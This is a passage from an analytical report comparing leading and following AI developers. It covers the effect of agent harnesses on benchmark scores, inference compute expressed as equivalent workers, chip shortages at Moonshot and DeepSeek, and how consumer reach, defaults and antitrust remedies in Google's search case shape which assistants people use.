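Some models also perform better in one harness than in another. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 98 scientific tasks in both Claude Code and Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code, while Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points higher in Codex. None of the four models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so both harnesses were built for other companies' models.

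Finally, the choice of outcome measure can hide a harness's effect. Li and colleagues found little change in the best of three attempts, but Kimi's average over three attempts rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to Moonshot's own harness. The better harness made Kimi more consistent but did not improve its best work much. Yao and colleagues likewise found that Sol's mean score changed little between most harnesses, while the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23 to 32 percent. That difference would matter more to a business that needs finished work than the mean score suggests.

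### Whether a better harness is a lasting advantage

A follower can get a good harness without building one. On Yao and colleagues' general tasks, OpenAI's own Codex ranked fifth or sixth of seven harnesses for each of the three OpenAI models, behind several that anyone can use. In Li and colleagues' study, OpenCode gave Kimi most of the gain that Moonshot's harness did (0.046 compared with 0.055).

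Improvements to a harness can also carry over to other models. Li and colleagues had Anthropic's Opus 4.8 revise a harness over four rounds, using three tasks and the model LongCat-2.0. The revised harness added simple rules, such as restoring the best version before finishing. It raised the average score by 0.12 on those three tasks, by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, and by 0.03 when GPT-5.5 used it, but it brought no clear gain on unrelated tasks. A follower that copies a leader's harness can therefore expect some of the benefit, and it can have an AI model do much of the tuning.

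The leader's harness is harder to copy if the leader has trained its model to work with it. OpenAI says it trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation and with summaries in place of long histories, and that ChatGPT and Codex run them the same way. A follower could copy the code that triggers a summary, but its model might write worse summaries or make poorer use of them. OpenAI's experiment doesn't measure the effect of this training, because it compared two harnesses with one model. That would require a second version of Sol, trained without retained reasoning.

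The indirect evidence is mixed. Codex did much better on Yao and colleagues' 26 tasks with images and other media, ranking first or second with all three OpenAI models. Yao and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark, AgencyBench, in which proprietary models did best with their own developers' tools. Zhang, Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on the original SWE-Bench Pro in a shared harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. But Dan and colleagues found that an agent with open network access could copy published fixes for that benchmark's tasks, so the gap may partly come from what each harness let the model look up.

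Followers can also do joint training, but it takes computing power and realistic practice tasks, and a follower short of either will be slower. A leader's harness therefore looks like an advantage that a competent follower can reduce, quickly where it depends on ordinary software and more slowly where it depends on training. A popular coding tool may still keep customers for other reasons, such as the trouble of switching.

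### Running the comparison

Public leaderboards can't settle how much of a score belongs to the harness. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out, most harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so an unusual result could come from either. Comparing two developers properly means running their models side by side:

1. Choose tasks that resemble the work in question, including long ones, and apply the six checks for a fair benchmark comparison.
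2. Run both models in a shared harness, preferably one that neither developer built.
3. Run each model in its developer's own harness, with the settings that developer recommends.
4. If the budget allows, run each model in the other developer's harness as well, which shows whether the harness is better in general or only suits one model.
5. Keep time limits and network access the same, and repeat every combination at least three times.
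6. Report the share of tasks fully completed, the cost per attempt, the cost per solved task and the time taken.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to split the variation in such scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, how well particular models and harnesses suit each other, and differences between repeated runs. With only two models, subtraction is mostly enough. In Li and colleagues' study, moving each model from Claude Code to its own developer's harness raised GPT-5.5's average by 0.019 and Kimi's by 0.055. Kimi therefore trailed by 0.036 less when each model used its own harness, which means the shared harness had slightly overstated GPT-5.5's lead.

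If a follower ties the leader when both models use a shared harness but trails when each uses its own, it has probably caught up in the model but not in the software around it. It should first try the best open-source harness, since that is much cheaper than retraining. A follower that matches the leader's success rate in both settings but needs twice as many tokens per solved task can finish only about half as many tasks on the same chips.

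## Counting how many copies each developer can run

Developers also differ in how many chips they have. To compare how much work their models could do, analysts can convert each developer's inference compute into an equivalent number of human workers:

workers = (*C* × *u* ÷ *k*) ÷ *t*.

*C* is the number of operations that the developer's inference chips could perform in a day at full speed. *u* is utilization, the share of that capacity the developer uses, and *k* is the number of operations it takes to process one token, so the expression in brackets gives tokens per day. *t* is the number of tokens the model needs to do what a person does in a working day.

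### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025 Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI and its model GPT-5. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for inference. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip that can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At full speed, OpenAI's inference chips would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. But chips running language models often wait for data from memory, so Epoch AI assumed they would average 5 to 30 percent of full speed, or roughly 10^25 operations a day.

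Epoch AI guessed from GPT-5's likely size that it needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which would let OpenAI process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It reached a similar estimate from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. If each took 4,000 tokens and API use added another quarter, GPT-5 was generating 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion.

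Converting tokens into workdays is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If each GPT-5 token accomplished as much as a token of human thought, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of 80 million workers. But on software tasks from METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

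This count of workers applies only to tasks that GPT-5 can do. If the model fails at a task no matter how many tokens it uses, *t* is infinite and the number of workers is zero. Most jobs include some tasks that GPT-5 cannot do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom. In Epoch AI's assumptions, utilization and operations per token each vary about sixfold, while tokens per workday vary about 33-fold, from 240,000 to 8 million. So the largest uncertainty is how many tokens make up a day's work, and better data on OpenAI's chips would narrow the interval only somewhat. The right value of *t* also differs between jobs. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take. An older method divides a developer's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain. At 10^15 operations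 a second per brain, this gives OpenAI only about 100,000 workers, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The number of copies running at once also differs from the number of workers, and depends on how fast each copy runs. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each copy ran at 50 tokens a second, OpenAI could have kept about 4.4 million copies running day and night. A developer can instead run fewer copies faster, but this greatly reduces its total output. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) models a very large model on 1,000 chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The fast copies are 30 times as fast, but together they produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens. To keep some fast copies for urgent work, a developer with few chips has to give up a much larger share of its total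 output than one with many.

### Comparing two developers

A comparison between two developers is more reliable than a count for either one, because much of the uncertainty cancels. If two models do the same work with the same number of tokens, an error in *t* changes both counts by the same factor. The ratio between the counts depends on how the developers differ in compute, utilization, operations per token and tokens per task.

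Suppose a follower's model is as capable as the leader's, but the follower has a tenth of the compute and its model needs twice as many tokens per task. All else equal, the follower has 0.1 ÷ 2, or one twentieth, of the leader's workers. If the leader has 7 million, the follower has 350,000. If the leader really has only 400,000, the follower has 20,000, and the ratio is still one to twenty.

Other differences can widen or narrow the gap. In each row of this table the follower has a tenth of the leader's total compute:

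| The follower's model and its use of compute | Share of the leader's workers | Workers, if the leader has 7 million |
|---|---|---|
| Same tokens per task | 1/10 | 700,000 |
| Twice the tokens per task | 1/20 | 350,000 |
| Twice the tokens, but half the operations per token | 1/10 | 700,000 |
| Twice the tokens, and half the leader's share of compute set aside for inference | 1/40 | 175,000 |

Needing twice the tokens is a realistic assumption. In one of the harness comparisons above, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used almost three times as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But a smaller or more efficient model can make up for the extra tokens, as the third row shows. Some followers have worked hard on efficiency because they are short of chips.

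### Compute at the largest American developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using for research, training and inference together at the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by OpenAI's:

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.00 |
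| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 0.91 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 0.68 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 0.57 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 0.35 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the evidence behind these figures varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's sales over time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave almost the same total, 1.64 million H100e. The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has an interest in making a rival look small, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's, which suggests an even wider gap unless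 Anthropic pays less for its chips or added most of them late in the year.

Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI at the end of 2025, but the intervals support a weaker claim. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, OpenAI had roughly a nine in ten chance of being ahead at all. The gap has probably narrowed since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for all of 2026.

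The main uncertainty for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory is how many of their parent companies' chips they get. Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of that. Google as a whole had about twice OpenAI's compute, so DeepMind may have had less than OpenAI.

The new figures can be used to roughly update the estimate of 7 million workers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research (including training) in 2025. Half of its 1.74 million H100e is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the figure Epoch AI used in October. If nothing else changed, OpenAI would have had about 13 million digital workers at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, so inference made up about 40 percent of the total. The same share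 of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e is about 470,000, enough for about 7 million workers if its models used compute as efficiently as GPT-5 did. Epoch AI did not make this update, and both worker counts are as uncertain as the original estimate. The ratio between them, about 1.8 to 1, is more reliable, though it still assumes that the two companies' models are equally efficient.

H100e is also an imperfect unit for counting copies, because it measures how many operations a chip can perform but not its memory. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6 times. A developer with newer chips can therefore probably run more agents than its H100e figure suggests.

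### Why Moonshot stopped taking subscribers

No comparable figures exist for Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American ones so far. However, events after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 give some indirect evidence.

K3 outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on some benchmarks, The Korea Times reported. On the Saturday after the release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had helped shorten America's lead from months to weeks. The next day, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, saying that demand over the previous 48 hours had "pushed close to the limits of our current capacity." Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. Many users had noticed that K3 ran more slowly than the best American models.

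Fedasiuk thought a shortage of chips would hold back Chinese developers. He wrote that Moonshot would probably have to spend billions of dollars on chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people a month, and that Chinese companies still struggle to make such chips in large numbers. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, agreed in comments to AP that Moonshot lacked the chips to handle the surge, but thought the main reason was probably that it had not fully anticipated K3's popularity. He added that K3 needs a lot of compute, which is plausible given its size. Even if Moonshot stores each of the 2.8 trillion parameters in only four bits, it needs at least 18 standard H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model.

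Both explanations can be true. Moonshot may have run out of capacity that weekend because it misjudged demand, and a company with many more chips could make the same mistake. Chip supply matters more for how quickly a company can recover. When demand for Anthropic's models surged in 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre from SpaceXAI, with about 300,000 H100e, and part of another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Moonshot has far less money, and American export rules limit which chips it can buy. Reopening subscriptions within days would support Su's explanation, while a pause of months would suggest a lasting shortage.

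K3's benchmark scores did not change when Moonshot closed subscriptions, but the number of people Moonshot could serve stopped growing. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. Other companies could then run K3 on their own hardware, which would help users but would not increase the number of copies Moonshot could run.

### DeepSeek's limits and China's total

Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese AI laboratories are trying to grow despite a compute shortage, reports that DeepSeek began rationing its chatbot on its website and app on November 15, 2026. DeepSeek said in on-screen messages that, for lack of compute, it would not continue long conversations that had been inactive for 72 hours and would read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens of a long file. So even if the model could analyse a 100-page contract in a test, it would read no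 more than the first 20 pages for these users.

A sudden rush to a new model is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's limits than in Moonshot's case, because Caixin describes a period when developers were updating their models more slowly. But DeepSeek had no paid subscription for its chatbot, though some users said they would gladly buy one. A company has good reason to ration a free service long before it runs out of chips for paying customers, so the limits show only that DeepSeek could not meet demand for a free chatbot.

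China as a whole has far more compute than either company. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total from the work that Chinese chips do:

1. Serving all users, from chatbots to recommendation and surveillance systems, takes about 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Only about 55 percent of inference chips are busy at any moment, so China needs about 431,000 of them.
3. Training adds about 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000.
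4. Many chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet installed. If 20 percent of the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, it has about 2.8 million H100e.

A share of 30 percent in the last step would give 1.9 million H100e, and 10 percent would give 5.6 million. Another ChinaTalk analyst separately counted chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and arrived at 2.7 million.

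The demand estimate seems to count idle time twice, which makes the close agreement between the two estimates less reassuring. Its total of 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips between runs. About 271,000 are working at a given moment, with 237,000 on inference and an average of about 34,000 on training, since ChinaTalk puts training at 298 million H100e-hours a year. Dividing 271,000 by 20 percent gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. ChinaTalk says that the two estimates could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

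The supply estimate would give China about 13 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That is close to Dean's estimate that China was using 14 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2024. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 lies between the corrected demand estimate and the supply estimate, so the claim is plausible but far from settled.

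ChinaTalk also suggests that China may have plenty of compute for inference but too few of its best chips for training. Heim expected nearly the reverse, that China could gather enough chips to train an excellent model but would struggle to serve it widely. Moonshot's experience fits Heim's view better. But a country can have enough inference chips overall while one of its developers runs out, because Moonshot can't use idle chips at Alibaba or ByteDance unless it can rent them.

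### Copies kept for the developer's own research

Developers also use a large part of their compute themselves. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI devoted about 900,000 H100e to research and development at the end of 2025. Using press reports, Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to serving users or the final training of its models. This research compute affects how soon the next model arrives.

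More and more of this work involves running AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges API customers. The top tenth used more than $7,000. Across the organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

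Epoch AI found in October that this spending had recently been doubling about every month. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read similar growth off OpenAI's chart, from about $150 a day in June to roughly $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, much of the increase may have been a single jump. Growth at this pace can't last long, since another year of monthly doubling would take the median from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. The computation probably costs OpenAI less than the API prices. If researchers switched to a more expensive model, their measured spending would rise even if they ran no more copies.

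An agent-workday measures running time, whether or not the agent gets anything done. People still have to supervise the agents. OpenAI says that in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Once researchers have no time to supervise another agent, more chips will not help much until agents need less attention.

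METR (2026) uses a simple model of how faster coding affects research. If coding takes up a share *β* of a researcher's time, AI multiplies code output by *M*, and nothing else speeds up, total research output is multiplied by

*U* = *M*^*β*.

If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, producing eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Producing twenty times as much would multiply it by about 4.5. Both figures depend on the assumption that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as choosing which experiments to run. If it can't, the gains are smaller.

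Experiments need chips as well. Dean expected a leading developer in late 2027 to spend only 6 percent of its compute on running AI researchers and 35 percent on their experiments, because running more researchers would leave too little compute to test their ideas. His forecast assumes extremely rapid progress, but any developer has to balance the two uses.

A developer can reassign its chips quickly. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after finding signs of dangerous cyber capability, and over the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. OpenAI moved enough chips to other models to offset about 85 percent of the decline. Moving chips from customers to research would be harder, since a developer would lose revenue and might break contracts. A follower with few chips has to choose between customers and research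 sooner. If Moonshot had met the demand for K3 with chips it used for research, it would have slowed work on its next model.

### Whether more copies can make up for a weaker model

One objection to these counts is that running more copies can't make up for a less capable model. If a model can't find a software vulnerability, a thousand copies of it won't either. Stroebl and colleagues also showed that repeated attempts don't help much when the method for checking answers is unreliable.

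The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that equal scores mean equal power. That claim assumes the models are equally good, and if they are, the leader still has more copies. If the leader's model is better despite the equal scores, the leader has better copies as well as more of them. Quality would reduce the leader's advantage only if the follower's model were better.

A developer can also use spare compute to get better work from the same model. The leader could run the same number of copies as the follower and give each one twenty times as many tokens, instead of running twenty times as many copies. How much that helps depends on the task. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, larger token budgets helped far more on very hard mathematics problems than on ordinary software tasks.

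A more serious problem with counting copies is that some work is hard to divide. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that standard models of technological growth leave this out. In these models, doubling the number of "virtual researchers" speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. In practice, someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and put the results back together.

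Twenty times as many copies can answer about twenty times as many customer questions or check twenty times as many programs for faults, because these jobs are independent of one another. Extra copies help less on a single project if some of its steps must be done in order. Suppose a tenth of the work has to be done one step at a time and the copies can share the rest perfectly. A follower with 20 copies would finish about 6.9 times as fast as one copy working alone, and a leader with 400 copies about 9.8 times as fast. The leader would need only about 30 percent less time than the follower.

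## Comparing reach to consumers

A developer also needs users who will give copies of its model work to do. In June 2026, the month before Moonshot released Kimi K3, about 7.3 million people in China used the company's Kimi app, while 382 million, more than fifty times as many, used Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The analytics firm QuestMobile made both counts, which appear in HK01's *內地AI原生APP用戶量排行｜DeepSeek未進前二 冠軍月活用戶近4億*. Kimi may have gained many more users since K3's release.

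### How distribution gives power

A company that controls a phone, a browser or a popular app can bring a model to people who never looked for one. It can preinstall an assistant on a phone or make it the default that answers when the owner presses a button or speaks a wake word. In September 2026, Chinese phone makers' assistants had 783 million monthly users, compared with 546 million for all standalone AI apps together, according to the QuestMobile figures in ITHome's *报告称红果免费短剧用户量超越豆包，成为抖音集团第二大应用* (2026). But the standalone apps had grown by 82 percent in a year and the phone makers' assistants by only 17 percent, so many people who already had an assistant on their phone installed another.

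Accounts make it harder to switch assistants, because an assistant can store a person's past conversations, preferences and files, and a rival starts without them. The owner of an operating system decides what other companies' assistants may do on it, such as listen for a wake word or press buttons in another app. The owner of an app store can refuse an app.

Reach also gives a company influence over what people read and buy. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured this influence for search engines in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results to test how much the order alone can steer clicks. Position mattered more when a query had many candidate results. An assistant that recommends a single product leaves its user less to compare than a list of search results does, though the experiment did not cover assistants. According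 to PYMNTS's own research, reported in *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), 31.4 percent of AI users turned to generative AI to find product links in February 2026.

A company can have this influence without an assistant. TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that, according to Meta, AI models for choosing advertisements contributed to an 8.3 percent rise in clicks on Facebook ads. Those models affect people who have never used Meta AI.

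### Counting users

OpenAI told journalists in December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, a level it had reached by the autumn, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google and Meta publish monthly figures instead.

| Assistant | Users | Period | Who reports it | What it covers |
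|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Over 1.2 billion (autumn 2026) | Week | OpenAI | ChatGPT worldwide |
| Gemini | 1 billion (August 2026) | Month | Google | The Gemini app, worldwide |
| Meta AI | Over 1 billion (October 2025) | Month | Meta | An assistant mostly inside Meta's other apps |
| Doubao | 382 million (June 2026), 419 million (September 2026) | Month | QuestMobile | China |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 167 million (June 2026) | Month | QuestMobile | Standalone app, China |
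| DeepSeek | 130 million (June 2026) | Month | QuestMobile | Standalone app, China |
| Kimi | 7.3 million (June 2026) | Month | QuestMobile | Standalone app, China |

Weekly and monthly counts still allow a rough comparison. Everyone who uses an app in a given week also counts as a user that month, so ChatGPT must have at least 1.2 billion monthly users. That is at least a fifth more than Gemini's total, if both companies count people the same way and Gemini has not grown much since August. But the Gemini figure leaves out people who read AI answers in Google's ordinary search results.

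Counts by different organisations can differ widely. etnet's *【ＡＩ】豆包、千問成全球第二、三大AI應用，千問月活躍用戶數飆552%* (2026) reported a Chinese ranking for February 2026 that put Gemini at 115 million monthly users worldwide. Google had claimed 650 million four months earlier, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up* (2025). The ranking probably missed some of the ways people use Gemini. Its figure for ChatGPT, 956 million a month, was much closer to OpenAI's own count of over 900 million a week.

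Developers can also share users. The user counts for Doubao, Qwen and DeepSeek added up to 679 million in June, but QuestMobile found only 499 million different people using standalone AI apps of any kind. CIW's *China's AI app market has one leader and one stalled challenger* explains that heavy users run three or four assistants.

### What happens when a default changes

Search engines have had defaults for much longer than AI assistants, and economists have tested how much they matter. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers. Before the experiment, 96 percent of them used Google for most of their searches. A browser extension recorded what they searched for and clicked on, and the researchers assigned them at random to a control group or one of three treatments:

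| Treatment | Result among people who had used Google |
|---|---|
| Choose a search engine, with help in setting it as the default | 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing |
| Take $10 to make Bing the default for two days, with no further instructions | 81 percent accepted. Bing's share among them was 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months |
| Take a payment to use Bing for two weeks, then make a free choice | With a payment of $10, 58 percent switched. A third of those kept Bing |

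Almost everyone in the first group chose Google, so the trouble of changing a setting wasn't what kept them on Google. Most had never used Bing enough to judge it. People who tried it had a higher opinion of it afterwards, and two-thirds of those who chose to keep it said it was better than they had expected. Among people still on Bing after the two-day offer, 38 percent preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users are persistently inattentive in this way.

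Many people hardly cared which search engine they used. A payment of $1 to use Bing for two weeks was enough to bring Bing's share among Google users to 31 percent. Others cared a lot, and even a payment of $25 raised that share only to 74 percent.

The researchers also reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people they had paid. These people noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to 9 points. If people treat assistants the same way, a developer whose model catches up with the leader's will gain few users until something makes people try it.

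Allcott and colleagues used their results to model how different policies would affect the American desktop search market. They estimated that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points, while asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would raise it by 1.3. The participants came from an online survey panel, and results might differ on phones. Microsoft supplied some of the data, three of the researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has done litigation consulting for Google.

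Stored memory should make people slower to leave an assistant than a search engine. But trying a rival assistant should also be easier, because someone can ask both the same question without changing any setting. The overlap among Chinese apps suggests that many people already do something similar. Researchers could test this directly by paying ChatGPT users to use Gemini for two weeks, letting half of them transfer their stored memory, and then comparing how many in each group stayed with Gemini.

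### Meta and Alibaba

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, says that 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in September (Meta 2026). That reach has not made its assistant, Meta AI, dominant. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that 3.5 billion people used a Meta app every day and more than a billion used Meta AI every month, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025). So roughly seven in ten daily users of Meta's apps did not use the assistant even once a month. According to Radio Generation's *Meta reports 3.5 billion daily users as AI push gathers pace*, Zuckerberg later said that use had risen sharply after Meta gave the assistant a better model, Muse Spark. He gave no figure and had an obvious reason to praise the new model, but his account is consistent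 with the assistant's quality, rather than Meta's reach, having limited its use.

Alibaba's Qwen grew mainly through promotion and links with other Alibaba services. In the February ranking, it had 31 million monthly users in January 2026 and 203 million in February, after Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on a Lunar New Year giveaway. That comes to about 17 yuan (roughly $2.50) for each additional user. Commentators cited in World Journal's *月活暴漲40倍 阿里千問APP用戶增長最多* (2026) also credited Qwen's links with Alibaba's shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay. Part of the jump may have been seasonal, because Doubao's user count nearly doubled in the same month.

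QuestMobile, which does its own count, put Qwen at 166 million users in March and 167 million in June. Most of the people the giveaway attracted had therefore stayed or been replaced by new users. Similarly, Bing kept nearly half of the people who were paid $10 to try it for two days. But Qwen had almost stopped growing, while Doubao added about 37 million users over the same three months.

Gemini's rise from 350 million monthly users in March 2025 to a billion in August 2026 is harder to explain. PYMNTS mentions Gemini's integration with Google's search engine as an advantage. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, partly credited the popularity of an image generator called Nano Banana. Both could be right, but the user totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

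*Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) describes a multi-year deal, worth billions of dollars, for Apple to build its rival Google's Gemini model into Siri. The deal extends the use of Gemini, but it adds less to Google's power than the same number of people using the Gemini app would. Apple controls both the iPhone and Siri, and could switch Siri to another company's model when the deal ends.

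### Courts and regulators

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search. Google had been paying Apple, Samsung and others more than $20 billion a year to make its search engine the default, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The government then asked for severe remedies, but Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or the Android operating system, to ban all payments for distribution, or to require screens that ask people to choose a search engine, according to DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025).

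The remedies he did order last six years and cover AI products as well as search. The main terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) are these:

- Google may still pay to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year.
- Google may not make access to its Play app store depend on a phone maker installing its AI products, or pay phone makers to keep rival AI products off their devices.
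- Apple and browser developers must be free to promote rival AI products even if they make Google's the default.
- Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index at marginal cost. These include a list of web pages and their addresses, the dates when Google first saw and last visited them, and spam scores.
- It must also give them, at least twice, the user data behind two of its ranking systems, after removing what would threaten privacy. It may keep its algorithms and trained language models.
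- It must offer them its search results and text advertisements under five-year licences. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its American queries, and the limit falls after that.

Competitors may use the shared data in an AI assistant. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, show a plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no security risk to the United States, according to MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*. OpenAI could plausibly meet those conditions. DeepSeek or Moonshot would probably fail the last one.

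These remedies have had little time to work. In May 2026 Mehta declined to pause the data-sharing order during Google's appeal, because any sharing was still months away. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in November the committee of experts overseeing the order told Mehta that AI companies could receive Google's results with a block on "grounding". Grounding means having a model base its answers on search results, so the block would remove much of the results' value to an assistant. The appeals court will hear the case in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). The government has asked the court to consider banning payments for default placement after all.

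Sharma expects the one-year limit to achieve little, since Google can outbid everyone else each year. Allcott and colleagues' experiment partly supports him. If a default works mainly by keeping people from trying anything else, people will stay just as unfamiliar with Google's rivals when Google wins the auction every year. The experiment also suggests that choice screens would not have helped much. In the researchers' simulations, the best way to shrink Google's share without making users worse off was to start people on Bing and ask them to choose later.

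European regulators have gone further by addressing what a rival assistant can do once installed. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission specified which Android features Google must open to other companies' assistants. The Commission had found that rivals lacked proper access to voice activation and to the permissions an assistant needs to act in other apps. Without those permissions, an assistant can recommend a restaurant but may not be able to book a table. The Commission also told Google to share anonymised search data with AI services that include online search. Google is challenging both decisions in court and has asked for interim relief.

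### What to count

An assistant's user count is the easiest figure to find, but it can fall while total use rises. In the year to June 2026, DeepSeek lost 20.3 percent of its users while time per user rose by 109.8 percent, according to CIW. Total time on the app rose by about two-thirds (0.797 × 2.098 ≈ 1.67). By September, the average user spent 137 minutes a month on DeepSeek and 133 on Doubao, so Doubao's much greater reach came entirely from having more users.

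Time spent is a poor measure for assistants that work unattended. OpenAI's agent Dots can prepare documents, write software and watch prices, using a computer and the apps a person connects to it, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). A person may spend two minutes giving it an afternoon's work. For agents, it makes more sense to count completed tasks and the users who have given the agent access to their email or allowed it to spend money.

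How many people a company can reach with such agents also depends on its computing power. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, also called Muse, in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). Zuckerberg said the agent needs so much computing power that Meta will take time to offer it elsewhere, so Meta cannot yet run an agent for each of the 3.64 billion people it can reach daily.

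It is hardest to measure whether users leave when a better model appears, though ChatGPT's growth gives a hint. Its weekly users rose by about 50 million a month between February and October 2025, then by about 25 million a month over the next four months. PYMNTS cites a report that attributes the slowdown to a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. Disappointment with the model seems to have slowed OpenAI's growth without reversing it. But net totals don't show how many people left and were replaced, or how many still ask ChatGPT small questions but now take their serious work to a rival. Finding that second group requires following the same users over time.

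## Comparing hold on businesses and software developers

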